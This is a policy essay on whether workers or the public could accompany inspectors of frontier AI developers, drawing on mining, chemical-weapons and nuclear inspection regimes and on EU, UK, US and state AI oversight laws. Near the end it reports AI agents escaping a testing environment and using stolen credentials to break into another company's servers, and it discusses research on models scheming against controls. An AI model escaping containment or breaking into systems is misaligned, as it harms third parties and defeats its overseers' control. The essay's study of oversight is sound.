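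California's version would be somewhat more generous to unions. According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm that advises employers, only someone who is neither an employee nor the workers' union representative would have to pass the good cause test. The inspector could also limit how representatives interact with workers and with each other. The trade secret provision is structured like the federal one, with the same fallback of consulting people who work in the area.

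Cal/OSHA acknowledges that more employers may refuse to let inspectors in if they object to the representative. It expects the rule to strengthen its grounds for warrants that cover both the inspector and the representative. If adopted, the rule would be state law, so California workers could keep the right to bring an outsider even if the federal rule is no longer in force.

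## Observers at chemical and nuclear sites

Governments have found ways to let outsiders watch inspections at chemical and nuclear sites, even though a visitor could learn how to make a nerve agent or where a reactor's defences are weak. That information is more dangerous than what was at stake in the OSHA dispute, where employers worried mostly that outsiders would leak trade secrets or recruit for a union. The people at risk may also live miles from the site or in another country, and a worker from the plant may not speak for them.

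### The observer at a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely inspects sites that member countries have declared. If one country suspects another of cheating, it can also ask for a challenge inspection at any location the other controls. The OPCW (2025) reminded its members in October that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves.

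Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives the OPCW's Executive Council 12 hours to block an inspection request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote to block it, and neither of the countries involved may vote.

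No inspector on the team may be a citizen of the country that asked for the inspection or the country being inspected. The requesting country may send one observer as its only representative. The observer can be its own citizen or come from a third country, and it must name this person in its request.

The treaty requires the inspected country to accept the observer "as a rule", but the country can refuse. The inspection then continues without the observer, and the refusal goes into the final report, which every member country receives. A mine operator who turns away a miners' representative can get a citation, but a government that turns away an observer risks only looking guilty. An innocent government might care a lot about that risk, but a guilty one may accept it to keep out a well-informed observer.

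Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the observer has a right to go as far as the edge of the site, but beyond that sees only what the inspected country allows (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). The country must give the inspectors some access, though it can negotiate how much. A government could therefore let the inspectors into a building and leave the observer at the fence, much as OSHA's trade secret rule could leave a union's hygienist outside the mixing room.

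The observer could still learn a lot at the fence. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they are doing and finding. The observer can recommend, for example, which building to enter, and the inspectors decide how much weight to give the recommendation. The observer can also contact their embassy at any time, and the inspected country must provide the means to do so. Specialists at home could help make sense of an odd piece of equipment while the inspectors are still on site. But the observer could also pass on secrets that have nothing to do with weapons, and Article IX and Part X do not require the observer to keep them confidential. The inspected country has to protect itself mainly by controlling what the visitors see.

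### How managed access works

The treaty's term for this kind of control is managed access. It lets an inspected site hide sensitive items or limit access to them, as long as the inspectors still get enough information to answer their question.

Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide plant abroad, which has a valuable and legal process to protect, is secretly making nerve agent. The plant's managers first brief the inspectors and point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan and negotiate over it. The host can remove confidential papers from the offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off the computers, which at an AI developer would leave inspectors with little to examine. If the inspectors take a chemical sample, the host can insist that the test show only whether it contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The inspectors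 would learn whether nerve agent was present, but not how the pesticide is made. In exceptional cases, the host can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation, and the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. But if the host refuses to lift a cover, the inspectors can't do it themselves, and the system depends on other governments drawing their own conclusions from the refusal.

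The host can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter but let them choose which ones. This is called random selective access in the treaty, and the host can also apply it to rooms within a building. Suppose the plant has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five. The table assumes that they will recognise the evidence if they enter the right building.

| Where the evidence is | How the inspectors choose | Chance of finding it |
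|---|---|---|
| 1 of the 20 buildings | At random | 25% |
| 4 of the 20 buildings | At random | 72% |
| 1 of the 20 buildings | At random from 8 that the observer correctly suggests | 63% |

Choosing buildings at random works fairly well against a large programme but badly against a small one. The last row shows how much an observer with good information could help. But the accusing government has to explain its suspicions when it requests the inspection, so the inspectors may already know which eight buildings to consider. An observer would help most if something on the site changed which buildings looked suspicious, such as a much larger ventilation system than expected.

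The time limits put inspectors at a disadvantage. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before they reach the country. It can then take up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, to let them into a site it has never declared. The inspectors can log vehicles leaving the site and check them, subject to managed access, but they may not search people or private cars, so someone could still carry out a notebook or a small flask. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

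### Nobody has requested a challenge inspection

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no country requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, so there is no record of how often governments refuse observers, what observers notice, or whether observers keep confidential information secret.

States have suspected violations without requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. The OPCW has investigated many times in Syria and has sent missions to countries including Germany and Britain, but under arrangements other than challenge inspections.

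Governments may prefer those arrangements because a challenge inspection is an open accusation. The Executive Council later reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some countries from cheating, but the lack of requests can't show whether it does.

Practice exercises are weaker evidence than real cases. In Slovakia in May 2025, 13 OPCW inspectors worked with live chemical agents in scenarios that included challenge inspections. They practised scouting a site, taking samples and keeping track of evidence. In December 2024, another 16 people had attended a workshop on the practical side of such missions. The OPCW lists what people practised but not how well they did, and doesn't mention anyone playing the observer. It does report that by the end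 of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member countries had not designated the points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. The exercises are evidence that inspectors are keeping up their skills, but they don't show whether an observer would help them find a hidden weapon.

### State officials at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, regulates radiation safety at American nuclear plants, but state and local governments may have to lead the emergency response outside the plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, residents pressed their states to take a larger role. Oregon put its own resident inspector at the Trojan plant in 1980, and several other states made separate arrangements with the NRC.

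The NRC replaced this patchwork with a national policy in 1989, which let officials from a state with a nuclear plant observe inspections there. Maryland wanted the same right for neighbouring states, because the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is three miles from its border. In 1992 the NRC extended the policy to states within about ten miles of a plant. New York asked for 50 miles, but the NRC thought the number of requests under that limit could disrupt its inspections.

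NRC's *Cooperation with States at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) sets out the current conditions for state observers. The head of the NRC's regional office must approve each request, and can limit the visit if it would make the inspection less effective. Normally only one observer attends. The state decides whether its observer is competent, but the observer must have "some general understanding of the nature of nuclear power". Observers must complete the plant's access training, stay with NRC staff throughout, communicate with the company through those staff, and behave as professionally as NRC inspectors. The NRC can end the visit if they interfere.

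These conditions probably rule out some of the benefits of accompaniment. An observer who can speak to the company only through the NRC is unlikely to hear much that the inspector doesn't. When the NRC was drafting its policy, Oregon's energy department stressed that, after eight years at Trojan, it considered "personal interaction with plant staff" essential to judging and influencing the plant's safety, according to the NRC's *Cooperation With States at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1989).

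The NRC's rules deal with disagreement better. Observers must promptly tell the lead inspector about any apparent violation. If their overall conclusions differ substantially from the NRC's, the state must also send those conclusions to the NRC in writing. The state may not share its comments with the public or the company until the NRC has reviewed them and issued its inspection report. The NRC may then publish them as an attachment to the report. An inspector who dismisses an observer's concern therefore knows that the concern may become public.

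Before they can attend, observers must sign an agreement to follow these rules and not to reveal the time or purpose of an unannounced inspection. OSHA, by contrast, declined to impose any duty of confidentiality on walkaround representatives.

The NRC has also given observers access to more information over time. The protocol in the Federal Register (1992) barred them from seeing companies' proprietary information or safeguards information, which covers how a plant protects itself against theft and sabotage. The NRC's *Cooperation With States at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) revised this rule to match what had become the agency's practice. Observers can now see both kinds of information on some inspections if they meet the legal requirements for access, and they may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This suggests the NRC's earlier experience with observers had not alarmed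 it. But these observers are state officials, who already work for a government and are probably easier to vet than a representative whom workers chose a week earlier.

Nuclear companies were much more willing to accept observers than the employers who fought OSHA's rule. When the NRC asked for comments in 1988, it received 14 letters from the industry, 13 from state offices and one from a public interest group. Most of the industry's letters supported letting state officials observe. The industry objected strongly to a separate provision that let states carry out some inspections for the NRC, because it feared that two authorities would interpret the same rule differently. The NRC kept that provision but attached strict conditions. State inspectors need qualifications modelled on those of NRC inspectors, and only the NRC can take enforcement action.

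### How often states observe, and what they find

It is hard to tell how often states use this right. NRC's *Final supporting statement for Cooperation with States at NPPs*, which estimates the paperwork that the policy creates, puts the total at 60 "responses" a year from 30 states and tribes. One passage bases this on two inspections for each state, which would mean 60 inspections, but another counts two responses for each inspection, which would mean 30. Both figures are estimates by NRC staff, not counts of actual visits. The country has 94 operating power reactors, so observers probably miss most inspections.

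More active involvement is rarer. The NRC has 24 cooperation agreements with 11 states, but it expects a state to do more than observe in only about one inspection a year. Illinois is the only state with an agreement to station its own engineers at plants.

Observation costs the states little. The NRC estimates that it takes them 540 hours a year altogether, worth about $171,000 at the hourly rate the NRC charges for its own staff. Indiana objected that it would have to hire a nuclear engineer for about $100,000 to do the job properly. The NRC replied that states should send people they already employ. This keeps the cost down, but some observers may know much less about reactors than the inspector does.

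The best evidence of a benefit is that observers learn from inspections. Indiana told the NRC that its inspectors benefited most from shadowing an inspection of Purdue University's research reactor when they discussed it with the NRC afterwards. The NRC holds such meetings only on request. State officials who understand the local plant may respond better in an emergency, which is a good reason to let them observe even if they never find a fault.

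Neither the NRC's 2025 directive nor its supporting statement reports how many violations observers have pointed out. The closest thing to evidence about results is Oregon's account of its time at Trojan, in which the state reported that it had never misinterpreted the NRC's safety requirements or distracted the company from the NRC's priorities. This counts against the industry's fear of confusion, but Oregon was judging its own work, and its resident inspector had a much larger role than an observer. The American evidence shows that a regulator can run such a scheme for decades at little cost, but not that inspections with observers find more problems.

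The NRC's inspection reports might allow a better test. Since observers must put substantial disagreements in writing, researchers could look for state comments attached to the reports and check whether the NRC later acted on them. Researchers would miss anything an observer only mentioned to the inspector during the tour, so the count would be too low. But even a few clear cases would be more informative than anything in the policy documents.

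The evidence on trust is no better. The NRC adopted its policy partly because it expected that states would understand its work better and that the public would then have more confidence in it. The 2025 directive repeats this claim without citing any survey of people who live near a plant. Many of them may not know that a state official attended an inspection.

None of these NRC documents describes an observer who leaked information, but that is only slightly reassuring because they are policies and cost estimates, not records of incidents.

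In 1997 the NRC authorised the Prairie Island Indian Community, a tribe that lives close to a nuclear plant in Minnesota, to observe inspections of radiation protection at the plant. The tribe had asked to accompany inspectors there. It is a better example of an affected group choosing its own representative than a state government is, but the NRC describes observation by tribes as very infrequent.

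### French local information commissions

In France, standing local information commissions let neighbours follow what happens at a nuclear site. Their members include local elected officials, environmental groups and trade unions. Their national federation, ANCCLI, had 35 member commissions, according to its *Rapport d'activités 2023* (2024). ANCCLI's guide for new members (2020) explains that the commissions are meant to strengthen nuclear safety by informing the public about the site and encouraging citizens to be vigilant.

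Members of the commissions sometimes attend the regulator's inspections as observers. They are closer to the public than an American state official is, since a member might be an environmental campaigner or a local teacher. They may also know less about reactors, although the federation can help. It commissions expert studies on nuclear safety and organises visits and other training for the commissions, according to an exhibition by ASNR (2026), the current French nuclear safety authority.

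Attendance may be more useful in France because the regulator publishes so much about its inspections. ASN's *L'information des publics* describes how ASN, the predecessor of ASNR, put its inspection follow-up letters on its website. Only someone who attended the inspection can tell what a letter leaves out. A commission member who saw a leaking valve, for example, could check whether the letter mentioned it and raise it at the next meeting if it did not.

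It is unclear how often commission members attend inspections, whether they have ever noticed something an inspector missed, or whether any of them has broken a confidence. The French practice is therefore evidence that a nuclear regulator can bring local people on inspections, but not that their presence improves detection. It could increase or reduce trust. Neighbours may be reassured that one of their own was present, or decide that the member has grown too close to the regulator, particularly if the member must keep part of what they saw confidential.

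## Who may inspect AI developers now

A miners' representative can enter a mine with an inspector because the inspector has a right to enter. Officials mostly lack that right at frontier AI developers. As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model's code and weights, California can demand reports, and the British and American governments can test models if the developers agree. None of these arrangements gives a developer's workers or the public a right to attend.

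| | Entry to premises | Tests of models | Documents | Who may help or come along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes | Yes | Experts the Commission appoints |
| EU Digital Services Act (largest platforms and search engines only) | Yes | Explanations of algorithms | Yes | Auditors, experts and others the Commission approves, and national regulators |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
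| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (a US bill, not law) | Private auditors and verifiers only | Private auditors and verifiers only | Yes | Verifiers' subcontractors |

### What the European Commission can demand

The strongest powers belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the office evaluate a model, if the documents it has requested are not enough, to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. The office can also investigate risks that matter across the EU, particularly after a warning from the independent experts on its scientific panel. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments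 to the Act, left it unchanged.

More detailed rules came into force eight days later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the full access the developer's own employees have. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer appears to have broken the Act and the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep the model off the European market while it investigates.

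The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could prepare its next model for them. But it means the developer may never learn what the evaluators tried, whereas a mine manager can follow the inspector everywhere during a walkaround. No other outsider would be there to notice if the evaluators tried very little.

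Neither Article 92 nor the regulation expressly lets officials enter a developer's premises, but some may still work there. A developer might argue that its weights are too valuable to leave the building, and the Commission might agree to use them on a computer inside it. The evaluators would then be there for a particular task and, unlike mine inspectors, wouldn't be free to look into other rooms. They also couldn't arrive unannounced, because the Commission must give reasons and set a deadline when it requests access.

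The lack of an entry power matters most for questions about how people work. Suppose a developer claims that its staff review every alert from the software that monitors its internal AI agents. Evaluators with access to the system could test whether the software raises alerts, but not whether anyone reads them overnight. The AI Office can ask about such procedures and request documents. But Queensland's industry representatives compared the paperwork with what people actually did, which is hard to do from an office in Brussels.

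Much of the outside testing in Europe may instead happen under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Signatories should engage independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, for each new frontier model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way and may face more requests for access.

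### Experts who work for the Commission

The Commission can appoint experts to carry out its evaluations. It can choose them directly from the scientific panel or find others through an open call. They need relevant technical knowledge and must be independent of AI developers. To judge their independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts going back at least 12 months.

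These criteria rule out the developer's own employees, who are the nearest equivalent of the furnace operator on a walkaround. They also count against evaluators who have recently worked under contract for a developer, although they may know the most about how these companies operate. A union's computer specialist or an engineer from a campaign group might qualify, but would then work for the Commission, not for the union or group.

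Developers may object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert is unsuitable. Workers and the public have no such opportunity. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the developer. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let them give their views before it closes the case. The regulation gives no other affected group a comparable role.

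Experts also have strict duties of confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code, and lets authorities request only the data they strictly need. The professional secrecy rule in the EU's treaties also binds the experts, even after their work ends. These duties barely hinder an expert whose job is to answer a technical question for the Commission, but a workers' representative under the same duties could tell colleagues almost nothing about the inspection. The NRC lets state observers share their comments once its inspection report is out, and a similar rule would be a compromise.

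### Entering the offices of online platforms

EU officials have broader powers over online platforms. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its officials can examine records, seal rooms, question staff and require explanations of algorithms. They can bring auditors and experts appointed by the Commission, officials from the national regulator, and "other accompanying persons authorised by the Commission".

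European law already allows outsiders to join an inspection of a technology company, but the European Commission decides who they are. Employees and users have no right to send a representative. A users' group could presumably attend only if the Commission thought its presence worthwhile, much as an OSHA inspector decides whether an outsider would help.

Google and Meta run platforms of this size and also develop frontier models. Officials could use this power to enter their European offices to investigate the platforms, but not solely to evaluate a model under the AI Act. They couldn't use it at a developer without such a platform.

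Adding a similar power to the AI Act might help less than it seems, because the main American developers do much of their research in the United States, and EU officials can't enter offices there without permission. Remote access works wherever the model is, so a right of entry would be most useful for checking working practices at a developer's European offices, though the relevant people may not work there.

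### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The British government relies on developers to cooperate. Its AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before and after release, but has no legal power to demand a model, a document or a visit. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Developers benefit too, because government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company doesn't.

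The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. It also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. The Trump administration has since announced plans to test frontier models before public release. The centre will do the testing, according to Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*.

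Invited testers can learn a great deal, as METR's employee did at Anthropic. But a developer can narrow the next test, delay it until just before release, or stop inviting the testers. Officials who depend on invitations may be reluctant to annoy developers, and would have to persuade them to admit a representative too.

American developers made further promises in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. OpenAI matched this commitment the same day, while the heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of slowing development without making similar commitments. The White House accord on external auditors also provides for an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. If the companies keep their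 word, someone other than the developer and its auditor will see those findings. But the committee will review each audit afterward, so its members won't be able to point out what the auditor misses during the inspection.

Federal officials can compel developers to hand over some information. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Officials can use a subpoena to get documents that a company would rather keep private, but they have to know roughly what to ask for. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to assess the risks and opportunities of AI by about the end of January 2027.

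OSHA can already inspect AI developers in the United States, because their offices and data centres are workplaces. If an electrician's complaint brought an inspector to a data centre, the employees could have a representative accompany the inspector under the ordinary walkaround rule. But the inspector would look for hazards to workers, such as exposed wiring, and would have no reason to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

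### Reports to the states

California has gone further than Congress, mostly by requiring developers to publish and report information. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and work with third parties. They must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

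New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens SB 53's 15-day deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks, but Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to SB 53. The provisions they list don't let officials enter a developer's premises or test its models, and don't give anyone the right to accompany officials. Officials therefore learn mainly what the developer reports. An honest quarterly summary can still leave out a problem its writers hadn't noticed, which is the kind of problem an inspection is supposed to find.

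Some states are also trying to organise a market for outside checkers. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates one for registering AI auditors. Connecticut has a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify developers against safety outcomes set by government. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a certificate would help a company in court without shielding it completely. (The essay also reports that SB 813 failed, but Lau and colleagues confirm that Newsom signed it.)

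### Private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national version of this idea. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced one part of that project as the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

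The bill has stricter rules for bigger companies. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, which is the more important job because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly.

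Verifiers would get timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report at least every six months, in this order:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
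4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department its response, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model, much as a mine inspector can close part of a mine. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, but a private verifier would carry it out. The bill gives officials no right to enter a developer's premises themselves.

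The developer could protect its secrets in ways that resemble managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could restrict what the annual auditors copy or write down and make them work on its premises. Any such precautions applied to verifiers would have to be narrowly tailored. The verifier's report would also have to describe any material limit on its access, so officials would at least know that the developer had kept something back, as they would if a chemical plant refused to lift a cover.

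Workers and the public would have no right to accompany the auditors or verifiers. Members of the public could confidentially report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but officials would only be required to review reports from developers.

The bill might also prevent states from filling this gap. It would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the auditing, disclosure and reporting of catastrophic risks. Unlike the June draft, it sets no three-year limit on this ban. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. If the bill passed, states probably couldn't start sending inspectors and representatives into AI developers to look for catastrophic risks.

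The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by early September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. A new version seems likely, because Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), three of the bill's six sponsors are Democrats, and OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

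### Developers that choose their own verifiers

The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. An organisation that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The same is true of the auditors under the White House accord and the evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice, but not of the experts the Commission appoints.

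Under the bill, an annual auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the GAO would report to Congress every year on whether they are. Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model laws of this kind, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. It expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than a law could.

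These rules deal well with obvious corruption, but a verifier can follow all of them and still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Much therefore depends on whether the government would catch it. Suppose officials wait for something to go wrong, and each year there is a 5% chance (an invented number) of an incident that exposes the verifier. The verifier would then have about a 60% chance of keeping its licence for ten years, and could win clients from stricter rivals throughout. If the Commerce Department instead ordered enough repeat assessments by other verifiers to raise the chance of exposure to 30% a year, the verifier's chance of lasting ten years would fall to about 3%. The bill allows such checks but doesn't require them.

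AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage. This would give insurers a stronger reason than verifiers to inspect carefully, particularly since the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. But the worst disasters, which are the ones that most concern people who want inspections of frontier developers, could cost more than any insurer can pay. An insurer has little financial reason to worry about losses beyond that point.

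A representative chosen by workers or the public would not depend on the developer for future contracts, and might make it harder for the verifier to skip awkward questions.

### Who speaks for workers and the public

Data & Society criticises the White House's plans on different grounds. A proposed working group on AI oversight would reportedly have included only government and industry, and Data & Society warns that this leaves out independent researchers, civil society, labour representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI affects. This complaint is about who designs the rules. A union could help write them without joining inspections, so the complaint doesn't directly support a right to take part in inspections.

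The argument for including the public in the assessment itself is stronger under the FRONTIER Act than under most safety laws. The bill defines protection against catastrophe as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A mine inspector who checks a roof against the approved plan makes a mostly technical judgement, but a verifier under this bill would also have to decide, with no representative of the public present, how much danger to the public to accept for the sake of a useful product.

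Consulting the public on a bill does not rule out giving its representatives a place on inspections. Congress listened to unions when it wrote the mining and workplace safety laws, and still gave workers a place on inspections. Lawmakers also received outside input on the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, credits researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve the bill, in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

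A better reply is that lay representatives may have little to add to such technical work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and how little agreement there is about the main risks. A representative is unlikely to solve the measurement problem, but the disagreement about risks is a better reason to bring one, since verifiers all from the same field may overlook the same things.

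For now, employees can report problems but can't accompany investigators. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to California's attorney general or to federal authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to people who use it. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers, and since August 2026 employees with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection from retaliation.

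Unlike representatives, whistleblowers can choose when to speak and may stay anonymous. But they have to realise that what they know is important, and decide alone to act on it. AI researchers probably have less to fear than the miners at Upper Big Branch did, because many of them could easily find other work. In September 2026 an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the company was gambling with people's lives. A public warning attracts attention, but an inspector would still need someone to explain where to look.

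Even without a new law, a large developer could promise in its published framework that a representative chosen by its staff may accompany outside evaluators. SB 53 makes such commitments legally binding, so California could fine the developer for breaking the promise, at least until the company rewrote its framework.

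## How AI developers differ from mines, factories and weapons sites

If a new law or a developer's own promise let a representative accompany inspectors, how much that person could add would depend partly on how closely an AI developer resembles the places where people already accompany inspectors. The table compares them on four points.

| | Where faults show up | Who knows about them | Who is at risk | What a visitor could leak |
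|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | Roof, air, machinery | Miners | Miners | Little, apart from business records |
| Factory | Machinery, fumes, working practices | Workers | Mostly workers | Trade secrets |
| Suspected chemical weapons site | Equipment, samples, records | Staff and the host government | Mostly people elsewhere | Trade and military secrets |
| Nuclear plant | Equipment, records, working practices | Staff | Staff and neighbours | Weak points in security |
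| Frontier AI developer | Logs, test results, decisions | Researchers and engineers | Mostly people elsewhere | Model weights, methods, security flaws |

In the last two columns, the AI developer is most like the suspected chemical weapons site, which is unfortunately the only case with no record of how observers perform.

### What there is to see

A miner can show an inspector a crack in the roof, but faults in an AI developer's safety work are harder to point out. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Someone walking through OpenAI's offices at the time would have seen no sign of the break-in.

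Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a careful test of the finished model would have missed the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, also says that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to be paid to examine such things from inside companies, but the Hugging Face incident supports the conclusion.

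Inspectors would therefore spend most of their time on records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need logs, records of decisions, details of training and time with staff. This work is slow, and a representative who joined for a day would mostly see people reading. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

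Watching closely may not help much either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They then gave the auditors three jobs:

- **Measuring bias.** The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model.
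- **Catching a dishonest developer.** The developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Seeing inside the model was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to a single layer of the model's internal calculations made most of the difference.

A dishonest developer could show an inspector and a representative the same false answer on a screen, and neither would notice. The experiment on dishonest developers used small, simple models, so the result may not carry over exactly to frontier systems, but a representative clearly helps less when the company controls what both people see.

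A representative could still help by knowing what to ask for. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was the only one by outsiders. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Somebody who had worked on the agents might have suggested another question or known that a particular log existed. Local knowledge in a mine is mostly about places, while at an AI developer it would be about which records exist, which experiments the company dropped and who objected to what.

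### Who knows where the faults are

The people with this knowledge are the developer's own researchers and engineers. They have not chosen a standing representative to deal with safety inspectors, and an employee who talks to outside investigators may be taking a risk.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News reports very different accounts from the two sides. OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what the information was.

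Korbak says the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warn that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

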